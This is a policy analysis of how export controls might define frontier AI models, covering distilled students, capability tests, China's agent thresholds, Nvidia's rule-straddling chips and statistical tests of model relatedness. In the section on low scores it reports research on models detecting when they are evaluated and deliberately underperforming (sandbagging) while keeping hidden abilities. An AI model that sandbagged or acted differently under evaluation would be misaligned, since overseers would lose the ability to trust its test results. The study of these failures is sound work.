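New York's legislature tried to cover student models directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers. It did not restrict transfers, but it defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill set no minimum cost for student models, so even a small one made by a hobbyist would have counted as a frontier model.

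The student (e) is close to the $5 million line. If a processor does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the student costs about $5.8 million. At $1.70 an hour, it costs just under $5 million. The act counted only compute for the "final training run", so the cost of having A write the text, about $14 million at $2 an hour, would probably not have counted.

Its definition of distillation was also limited to "supervised" techniques, in which a larger model or its output trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Reinforcement learning with A as the grader would probably not have qualified. A student as large as its teacher would not have qualified either. A student's own student was also excluded, because the clause applied only to models distilled from the first kind of frontier model. The definition left unclear whether a student that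 keeps nine-tenths of its teacher's test scores has "similar" capabilities.

The clause would have had little effect on small companies in any case. A developer had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, about the compute cost of seventeen students like (e).

The distillation clause never took effect. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, signed the act in December 2025, and signed the changes in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the changes removed the clause. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts operations as California's Senate Bill 53 does. By that count, the student (e) is at about a twenty-fourth of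 the 10^26 threshold, regardless of its teacher.

### The American advisory on six Chinese companies

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies recommend that American companies watch for unusual accounts, share information, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

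One of the agencies' allegations is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Commerce had restricted by name in June. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights. Even if Commerce's order had still been in force, it would not have covered a model trained this way.

The advisory lists many teachers but gives little evidence that an outsider could check, and some entries are puzzling. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3, but those teachers came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of both students. The agencies may mean later versions with the same names, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot has 18 entries from four American companies. One is an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download, and two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", are names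 for the same Google model.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek had answered a similar charge a year earlier, in material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It said it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

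The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. The price of the answers can't account for much of the difference, since ten billion tokens at $15 per million, the list price of Claude Sonnet 4's output, would cost $150,000. Distillation mainly saves the student's developer the work that went into making the teacher good.

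According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, China's AI sector turned to distillation to try to close the gap with American models. Even if that is true, distillation may be only one of several reasons for the Chinese companies' progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures on campaigns against Claude measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The best evidence would be a comparison like DeepSeek's, between the same model trained with and without the American models' answers. Only the accused companies could run it, and they have no obvious reason to publish a result that supports the agencies' claim.

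### Whether a student is the controlled model in another form

The case for controlling students can be set out in four premises.

1. Officials control Model A because of what a recipient could do with it.
2. A student trained on A's answers can do the same things.
3. The student can do them because of A.
4. If a file gives the recipient the same abilities from the same source, its transfer should need the same permission.

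The first premise fits BIS's stated reasons for entry 4E091. Whether the second holds depends on the student model. It is roughly true of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model on the tests in the table, but false of the smallest one. If a developer used A's answers to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that model failed at everything that made A worth controlling, a rule based only on descent would still require a licence to export it.

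The third premise is difficult to apply to web text. If A's answers make up 0.5% of a 15-trillion-token web collection, a developer that trains on the collection uses 75 billion tokens of A's output without ever querying A. The deliberate distiller in the earlier example used only 10 billion. The distiller probably learned more from A, because it chose its questions to teach particular skills, but a rule based on the amount of text would treat the web-trained model as the closer descendant. A rule with no minimum amount would make almost every new language model a descendant of the most widely used chatbots. BIS and the Commission avoided this by excluding published or publicly accessible text.

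When a student model has several teachers, it is harder to identify which one gave it a dangerous skill. If only one of Moonshot's 18 listed teachers were controlled, officials would have to show that the student had learned the skill from that one. Under BIS's note, if several unpublished models supplied more than 10% of the training, the exporter would add the training operations of only the largest. This determines how many operations to count, but not which teacher the skill came from. The wording is also unclear about eleven unrelated teachers that each supply an eleventh of the text, since none passes 10% alone but together they supply all of it.

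The fourth premise is the most doubtful. If a rival trains a model from scratch that matches A, then by the first premise it is just as dangerous as A's student, so the student's origin seems to add nothing to the case for controlling it. A defender could reply that origin is useful because a developer knows which teachers it used before anyone has tested the student. That is a good reason to test students of controlled models early, but a weaker reason to restrict them regardless of the test results.

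Origin might matter more for jurisdiction. American export rules reach foreign-made products only through some American connection, such as components or chips. A student model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips contains no American weights, so its American teacher may be the only connection. Congress or BIS would have to decide that training on an American model's answers is enough, and officials would then have to prove that it happened.

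New York's abandoned clause matched the argument better than a rule on descent alone, because it required both an origin in a frontier model and similar capabilities. But an official who has tested a student model's capabilities already knows whether it is dangerous. Its descent could then help show that the law covers it, but would be of little further use in deciding whether the transfer should go ahead.

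## Defining by capability: tests, rankings and functions

A capability rule controls any model that can perform a stated task at a stated level, whatever the model's name, size or origin. The task might be breaking into a well-defended network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. An official who has tested a distilled model for such dangerous abilities has little need to know which model it was distilled from. Some drafters describe the task in words, others set a score on a test, and China has proposed using a model's place in a world ranking.

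### Functions described in words

In January 2020 BIS began to control one kind of AI software for analysing satellite and aerial images. The entry covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard design for recognising images. The software also had to let users mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface; even out differences in the scale, colour and rotation of those examples; train a network on them; and use the network to find the same kind of object in other images. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

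BIS put this software in the 0Y521 series, the holding category that Mayer Brown later suggested for AI models. The Y stands for the product-group letter, so the software was 0D521. The series lets BIS control an item before working out a permanent entry for it, and because BIS publishes the description, every company gets the same notice. An item stays in the series for a year. BIS can renew it for two more years if the United States has proposed the control to its international partners, and after that only by a special decision of the Under Secretary. Otherwise the item becomes EAR99.

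The entry was narrow because BIS described the method as well as the function. Model A could probably find vehicles in a satellite photograph if asked in plain English, but the entry wouldn't cover it, because its developer didn't design it for that purpose and it can do the job without training a convolutional network. A similar entry for general-purpose models would have to leave out the method, so it would be much harder to keep narrow.

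China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 has this difficulty. The commerce ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), give two examples from the AI list. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. A good general-purpose model can do both. If the entries cover every model with these abilities, they cover most capable programming assistants, and the stricter entry allows no licences. If they cover only tools built for these purposes, they may miss the most capable models.

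In its answers, the ministry describes the controls as precise and limited and says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, which favours a narrow reading. The exemption for published technology narrows the controls further. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that anyone could already download the weights of GLM-5.3, a strong programming model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when the ministries proposed the controls.

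American drafters have tried broader wording. The 2023 executive order covered large general-purpose models that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and evading human control by deception. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill, would have put similar language into export law. But neither text defined how much help counts as "substantially" lowering a barrier. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and used the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in the meantime. Commerce had not replaced that threshold when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

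Less depends on the wording of the executive order of 2 June 2026, because its programme for advanced models is voluntary, and the order neither prohibits models that fit its description nor requires a licence for them. Mayer Brown reports that OpenAI limited its June release at the government's request and called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Until officials publish such a process, a developer can show them what a model can do without knowing which results would worry them.

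### Scores, and China's numbers for agents

A test score can specify how capable a system must be more exactly than a description in words. The most detailed official attempt to set such scores is in the Chinese draft's entries for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The table below shows the thresholds, as listed by Rong. The draft would restrict an agent technology that meets every threshold in at least one row.

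| Ability | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of the subtasks |
| Working together | Runs at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice a single agent's time, with 85% consistency |
| Using tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

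Under a separate set of conditions, a system must either plan at least 20 steps ahead or run 10 agents at once, and it must also control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat 90% of humans at standard games. Rong thinks this could cover the decision-making technology behind game-playing systems from companies such as Tencent and NetEase, though not the games themselves. The draft would also make the same entries stricter for some uses, prohibiting exports of high-performing agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

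These figures are less demanding than they look. If one failure spoils the whole task, an agent that completes each subtask with 90% probability would finish a chain of 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per subtask, it would finish about 82% of the time. An agent at the planning threshold would therefore fail most long tasks unless it could notice its mistakes and try again. The figures also don't depend on the type of task, so twenty steps of booking travel would count the same as twenty steps of attacking a power company, although only the attack is a reason for an export control.

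Any measured rate also has a sampling error. An agent whose true success rate is 92% has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring below 90% on a sample of 200 subtasks. An exporter who wanted to avoid a licence could repeat the test until the agent scored low enough, so the rule should fix the sample in advance and require the exporter to report every run.

玉渊谭天 defends numerical indicators on the grounds that companies no longer have to guess what regulators want. That is an advantage over the American letters. But the same commentary reports that, in the few months between the first draft and the published one, officials kept adjusting some of the AI entries to follow the industry. They would probably have to keep adjusting them.

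### Running a test on Model A's relatives

Suppose BIS wrote 100 network-intrusion tasks, kept them secret, and controlled any model that could solve at least 50 under fixed conditions. If Model A solved 70, its relatives might fare as follows.

| Relative | What the tester must do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Checkpoint at 60% | Train it briefly to follow instructions, then run the tasks | Somewhat below A, perhaps still controlled |
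| (b) Fine-tune | Run all the tasks again | Depends on what the fine-tuning changed |
| (c) 4-bit copy | Run the tasks on the compressed version | Close to A, so controlled |
| (d) Copy with adapter | Attach the adapter to A | Depends on the adapter, which nobody can test alone |
| (e) Student | Run the tasks | Controlled if it solves 50 |
| (f) Two products | Decide whether to remove the safeguards | Depends on that decision |

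The student (e) is the best argument for a capability rule. It has far fewer parameters than China's threshold of 2 trillion, and it exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 operations only if the exporter counts the 1.5 × 10^26 used to train A. Neither size nor training compute matters under the intrusion test. If the student solves 60 tasks, its transfer needs a licence, whether or not anyone can show where it learned to solve them. If it learned from A only to sort customer complaints, it will solve almost none, and its developer can export it without one. The same test applies to a rival's model trained from scratch.

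Testing a checkpoint as it stands can understate its capability. A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues text and may not follow instructions at all, so it could score close to zero on a test that it would do well on after a little post-training. A rule that judged the model before post-training would let a developer export a nearly finished model.

Running the tasks takes little compute. If A makes ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks and uses a million tokens on each attempt, it processes a billion tokens. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is about 10^21 operations, or 1/150,000 of its training compute. 玉渊谭天 likewise says that safety testing costs far less than training, so many research institutes and governments can afford it. Most of the expense is in paying experts, who must write realistic tasks and then spend weeks looking for the best way to use each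 model. A government could afford that for the leading models of the year, but hardly for every fine-tune that someone wants to send abroad.

### What a low score leaves open

A model doesn't have one fixed score. What it achieves depends on its instructions, its tools, the number of attempts and how long it may work. A careful rule would therefore control a model M if

max S(M, e) ≥ T

where S is the score, e is a way of using the model, T is the threshold, and the maximum covers every way of using it that costs no more than a stated budget. Testers can try only some of these. A high score proves that the model has the ability, while a low one may only mean that the testers missed a better method.

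OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the problems in one version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, depending on the program that gave it files and tools. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues found that even changing only the random seed, which affects the tokens a model picks, could move a score on a 30-question mathematics exam by several percentage points. They found that the wording of the prompt and the hardware also affected scores.

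Repeated attempts matter most when success is easy to recognise. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tries. The 92% figure applies to an attacker who can try unnoticed on a private copy of the target, while an attacker whose first failure raises the alarm has only the 5% chance. The official writing the rule has to decide which attacker to plan for, and the choice can move a model from far below the threshold to well above it.

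The model itself may behave differently in a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have correctly picked the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models can also fail a test deliberately. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that models would follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones.

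Developers normally want high scores, but under an export control a low score lets them avoid a licence application. If BIS published its 100 tasks, a dishonest developer could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability, but if BIS kept them secret, an honest developer couldn't classify its own model. The State Department's random test keys had avoided this problem for encryption, because a product couldn't encrypt correctly with some keys and not others. Fresh tasks for each model would help in a similar way, but people would have to write them and make sure they were equally hard.

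Fine-tuning can partly check whether a model has an ability that it doesn't show in tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Testers therefore do better with access to the weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service, than with ordinary customer access.

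The same considerations largely decide case (f), in which A's weights are sold with two sets of safeguards. If testers use each product as a customer would, the version with stricter safeguards may refuse most of the tasks and so appear harmless. Sometimes they would even be testing a different model. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, whose score is little evidence of what Fable 5's weights can do. The 2023 executive order expressly covered a model even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. That is the right approach for a transfer of weights, since the safeguards may not survive it.

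It fits remote access less well, since a customer who never holds the weights has to defeat the safeguards from outside. Mayer Brown suggests that the June letter on the Claude models could be read narrowly, as an attempt to address their offensive outputs rather than to claim power over AI models generally. On that reading, testing the complete product would make sense, and better safeguards could mean that the product is no longer controlled.

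### A result for one version

A test result applies only to the version tested. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek released a new version of its V4-Flash model with the same structure and size as the preview. DeepSeek had redone only the post-training, according to IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. A parameter test would classify both versions the same way, but a capability rule would require a new test. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 nine weeks after GLM-5.2 and rated it 50% better in its own evaluation of how the models felt to use. If a full official test takes a month, a company that updates this often would spend about half its time waiting.

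Testing also has to wait until the model exists. A company can plan ahead for a compute threshold, but under a capability rule it learns whether a model is controlled only when the model is good enough to test, and foreign engineers may already have been working on it for months. The company could test checkpoints during training, but it would have to decide how often to test and what to do about an ability that appeared between two checkpoints.

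As with encryption, one problem with an absolute score is that everyone else catches up over time. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models reached the level of the best closed ones after about three months on average. There was still a gap in August 2026. DeepSeek's open V4-Pro scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, a combined set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to IT之家. But a general index can mislead about a particular danger. Several other models found the same vulnerabilities that had led Commerce to restrict Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was stronger overall.

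Once a published model can solve 50 of BIS's tasks, requiring a licence for a closed model that solves 55 achieves little. The rule could exempt closed models from the licence requirement if they do no better on the same tasks than the best published model. BIS tried something like this in entry 4E091, but had to use training compute as a stand-in for ability. A direct test would let officials compare models on the ability that worried them, but they would have to test the leading open models regularly, and many of those are foreign. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the five best open-weight ones in August.

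### A place in the top ten

China's draft deals with a rising standard by ranking models. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) explains that a note in the draft defines the top ten by mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The size tests already cover Model A, so the ranking would matter only for a smaller model such as the student (e).

If a Chinese company made (e) and it ranked ninth on 1 June, the company would need a licence to install the model's unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers. IT之家 lists ten Chinese models released between then and mid-August 2026. If only three new models overtook (e), it would drop to twelfth, and the company could send the same weights to that customer without a licence. A model that didn't need a licence can also come to need one if a competitor withdraws its model or the organisers of a ranking change their tests. The Intelligence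 Index was at version 4.1.1 that summer, and a new version can put models in a different order.

The word "mainstream" is vague. One of the ten releases, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, makes video, so it has no obvious place in a ranking of language models. Rankings also often list the same model several times with different settings for reasoning time. If each setting counts separately, two companies could fill the top ten, and the test would not cover anyone else's models. Public evaluators mostly use models through an interface, with the developer's safeguards in place. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes such access, so the restricted weights would be classified by testing an unrestricted product.

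A more basic objection is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. If (e) could help someone design a pathogen in June, it could still do so in August. If the models that overtook it were all closed, the foreign customer would have no free substitute. American companies could even remove Chinese models from this control by launching better ones of their own.

Rank makes more sense if the aim is to protect a technological lead, because a model that falls to twelfth place has lost much of its value as a national asset, even if its capabilities have not changed. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the previous revision added battery-manufacturing technologies, and takes this as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in them. China's commerce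 ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue promptly when they are no longer advanced.

The EU's AI Act also compares models with the leading ones, but a model's status under it is more stable. Its "systemic risk" category is for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act only presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the numbers of parameters and operations, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results, as well as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission also considers how many people use the model, and presumes a high impact on the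 market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

Under Annex XIII, the Commission could designate the student (e) even if its own compute were far below the threshold. A designated model doesn't lose that status automatically when ten better ones appear, because its provider has to request a reassessment and must wait at least six months before doing so. But the Annex has no scores or weights for its criteria, so a developer can't work out alone whether its model would be designated. Not all of the criteria would suit an export rule, either. The number of business customers helps show how widely a fault could spread through the European market, but not what a foreign army could do with one copy.

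### Using size to choose which models to test

Since tests are slow and size is a poor measure of danger, many proposals use size to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what happens to them. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute this way. A working group convened by California's governor similarly concluded in June 2025 that compute thresholds were the most attractive of the simple measures but worked best combined with others. In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before they could deploy them. The bill doesn't set a score that a model must stay below.

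An export rule could combine the two steps. Officials would test any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, including those a teacher model used to write its training text, and would require a licence only if the model solved 50 of the intrusion tasks. The student (e), at 1.42 × 10^25 operations, would have to be tested, and its developer could export it freely if it solved fewer than 50. Counting the teacher's operations is easier to justify here than in a rule that restricts transfers directly, because a mistake would lead to an unnecessary test rather than a lost sale. For the same reason, officials could set the compute threshold lower than if it alone decided which models needed a licence.

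Hooker's objection applies to the first step, because a model below the compute threshold never reaches the test. The rule would need separate triggers for subjects such as biology, or a power like the Commission's to single out a model whatever its size. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to the second step, arguing that whether a model's output does harm depends on who uses it and for what, which testers can't learn from the model alone. A program that finds vulnerabilities helps a network's owner as well as an intruder. This is a strong objection to banning models because of their test scores, but a weaker one to requiring a licence, since a licensing officer can ask who the customer is.

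Officials would also need a default for models that haven't been fully tested and for tests with unclear results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security than its earlier models. It hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. An export rule with the same default would control every large model until its developer showed that it lacked the ability, and the developer could offer only low scores as proof. Under the opposite default, a developer could export a large model while officials were still looking for a way to bring out its abilities.

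## Near-duplicates: products made to fall outside a rule, and ways to prove that models are related

A company may be able to build a product that does nearly the same job as a controlled one but falls outside the rule, whatever property the rule measures. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did this openly and legally in 2022. If the near-duplicate is an AI model, officials may also have to prove that it came from the controlled model. Researchers have developed several tests for this.

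### Nvidia's chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) created entry 3A090 for advanced chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of trillions of operations the chip could do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and it could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

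Within a month, Chinese suppliers were offering a new Nvidia chip, the A800, with 400-gigabyte-a-second links (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the entry also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach the faster rate. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of its newer H100. The company cut the link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and reduced the chip's 64-bit performance, which scientific computing needs but AI training hardly uses.

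Slow links hamper training, because developers divide the work among many chips that constantly exchange results. Engineers can work around them, as DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its engineers avoided the method that needs the most traffic between neighbouring chips, scheduled communication to overlap with calculation, and fitted each eight-chip machine with eight fast network cards.

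A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below the old limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS removed link speed from the criteria. A data-centre chip now needed an ordinary licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more. BIS added performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For somewhat weaker chips, exporters had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China.

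| Chip | Processing score | Links (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | None | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | None | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | None | None |

A senior official told reporters that the new rule was aimed at the A800 and H800, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Export Compliance Daily reports that officials credited the density threshold with catching these chips. However, both chips score above 4,800, so removing the link-speed condition was enough to catch them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says that the density threshold should "preempt future workarounds".

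Even so, Nvidia soon designed the H20, L20 and L2, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. The H20 has the same chip area as the H100 but much less usable processing power, so its performance density is low. Its links to other chips run at full speed, and it reads from memory faster than the H100 does, which makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too.

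American policy then changed direction in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider case by case, under certain conditions, applications to sell China chips that score below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The processing limit is more than four times the one that had applied to the A100. In November, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia is still designing chips to fit the rules, though. Liu, in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, cites two employees who expect small shipments of another chip tailored to Chinese customers by the end of the year.

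The 2022 entry was weak because it joined its two tests with "and". Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two numbers to fall outside it, and it reduced the one that its customers would miss least. Joining the tests with "or", as China's draft for AI models does, prevents this, but each limit then has to make sense on its own. CSET explains that BIS added a density test and an exemption for most chips not meant for data centres because a processing limit of 1,600 alone would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips.

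A rule based on a single number can work if nobody can lower that number without also lowering the ability that worries officials. Link speed failed that test, and so do an AI model's parameter count and training compute, since a pruned copy or a distilled student model can keep much of the original's ability. BIS could still repair its chip rule after a year because chips take months to manufacture and China needed many thousands of them. But the recipient of a near-duplicate of Model A would need only one copy, which a company could send abroad in a little over an hour on a fast connection.

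### How a model could fall outside each definition

| Definition | A near-duplicate that falls outside it | What officials would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The same weights, or slightly changed ones, under another name | Show that the weights are A's |
| Training compute | A model whose training several companies shared | Show that the separate runs produced one model |
| Parameter count | A smaller model with similar abilities | Change the limit |
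| Descent | A student, or a derivative with no record of its origin | Show that it came from A |
| Capability | A version that scores just below the line | Test it better, or change the line |

Proof that two models are related could decide a case under three of the definitions, but not under a parameter limit or a capability test, because neither depends on where a model came from. Developers often don't supply this proof. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets developers name a parent model but neither requires nor verifies it. More than 60% of the models there list no parent.

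### Why comparing files isn't enough

The simplest evidence is a hash of the whole file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do, so a match proves that an exporter sent Model A's exact file. A mismatch proves almost nothing, because changing one of A's 2.5 trillion weights or saving the same weights in another format produces a completely different hash.

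Comparing the weights number by number tolerates small changes, but a developer can also rearrange the numbers without affecting what the model does. Many language models contain blocks that calculate

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

where x is the input, G, U and D are tables of weights, σ is a simple function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Row 5 of G, row 5 of U and column 5 of D together form one hidden unit. If someone swaps units 5 and 900 in all three tables, the block adds up the same products in a different order and gives the same output. One common 7-billion-parameter design has 11,008 units in each block. The number of possible orders for a single block has about 40,000 digits.

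### Testing whether two sets of weights are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom of order to build a statistical test. Developers start training from random weights, so in two independently trained models there is no reason for unit 5 of one to resemble unit 5 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two models began from separate random weights. For each block, the test works as follows.

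1. Compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
2. Measure how well the pairing follows the original numbering, using r = 1 − 6Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and π(i) is the partner of unit i. If every unit pairs with its own counterpart, r is 1; for unrelated models it should be close to 0.
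3. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between independent models.

The researchers then combined the p-values from all the blocks. They tested the method on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its fine-tunes, the p-values were below 10^-307. One fine-tune, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion tokens on top of Llama 2's, or 37.5% of the original amount. That is more than the one-third at which the European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider, so even a heavily modified model can be easy to trace.

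Reordering the units after fine-tuning defeats this version of the test, because the pairing no longer follows the numbering. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs the units twice, once by the signals from G and once by those from U. Reordering has to move both signals together, so the two pairings still agree in related models. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as p-values should be. Its results for every related pair were close to zero, and they stayed very small when the researchers replaced one of a fine-tune's blocks with a newly trained one.

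The second test also works on models of different sizes. It identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point for two smaller models. The test would probably still detect a copy of Model A pruned to below China's limit of 2 trillion parameters.

False alarms seem to be rare if the threshold is strict enough. The team trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the pair at four points in training with four versions of the test. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance predicts. An official who compared A with a million unrelated models and flagged every p-value below 0.01 would wrongly flag about 10,000 models. Related models usually give far smaller p-values, so the official could set a much stricter threshold and still miss few related models.

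A positive result doesn't show which model came first. If A's developer and a rival both started from the same published model, the test would be positive even though neither of their models came from the other. An examiner would have to compare both models with the published one, and perhaps also with early checkpoints.

### Weight fingerprints and reconstructed merges

Other methods reduce a model to a fingerprint that can be stored and compared later. In *HuRef* (2024), Zeng and colleagues multiply certain weight matrices together so that any reordering P cancels out, since (WP)(PᵀV) = WV. They turn the result into a picture of a dog so that people can compare models by eye. Zhu and colleagues found other changes that defeat this fingerprint without affecting the model's behaviour.

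*REEF* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, compares the internal signals that two models produce when processing the same sentences. It works on models of different widths, and reordering a model's units doesn't affect the result. However, it gives a similarity score rather than a p-value, so an examiner has to use known cases to learn how similar unrelated models can be.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven methods of testing whether models are related, using models whose ancestry is known, including fine-tuned, pruned and compressed ones. Its language models have about 30 million parameters. Model A is some 80,000 times larger, so the results may not carry over to it.

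Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples between 100 and 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes of a typical small one. It then compares the sample with a database of well-known models, and it can decline to give a verdict. It also estimates the ingredients of a merge. Most merging methods are close to a weighted average:

merged weights ≈ a × (weights of model 1) + (1 − a) × (weights of model 2)

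The same equation holds for the sampled weights, so the tool can find the value of a that fits best. Officials can then say, for example, that 30% of a merged model's weights came from A. But those weights might account for all of the dangerous ability or none of it.

### Evidence from a model's answers

Often nobody outside the company has a model's weights. If a foreign firm offers its model only online, an American developer that suspects copying can only ask it questions. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, because unrelated models learn from much the same web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that two independently trained models' predictions were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were, even though Code Llama is a fine-tune of Llama 2.

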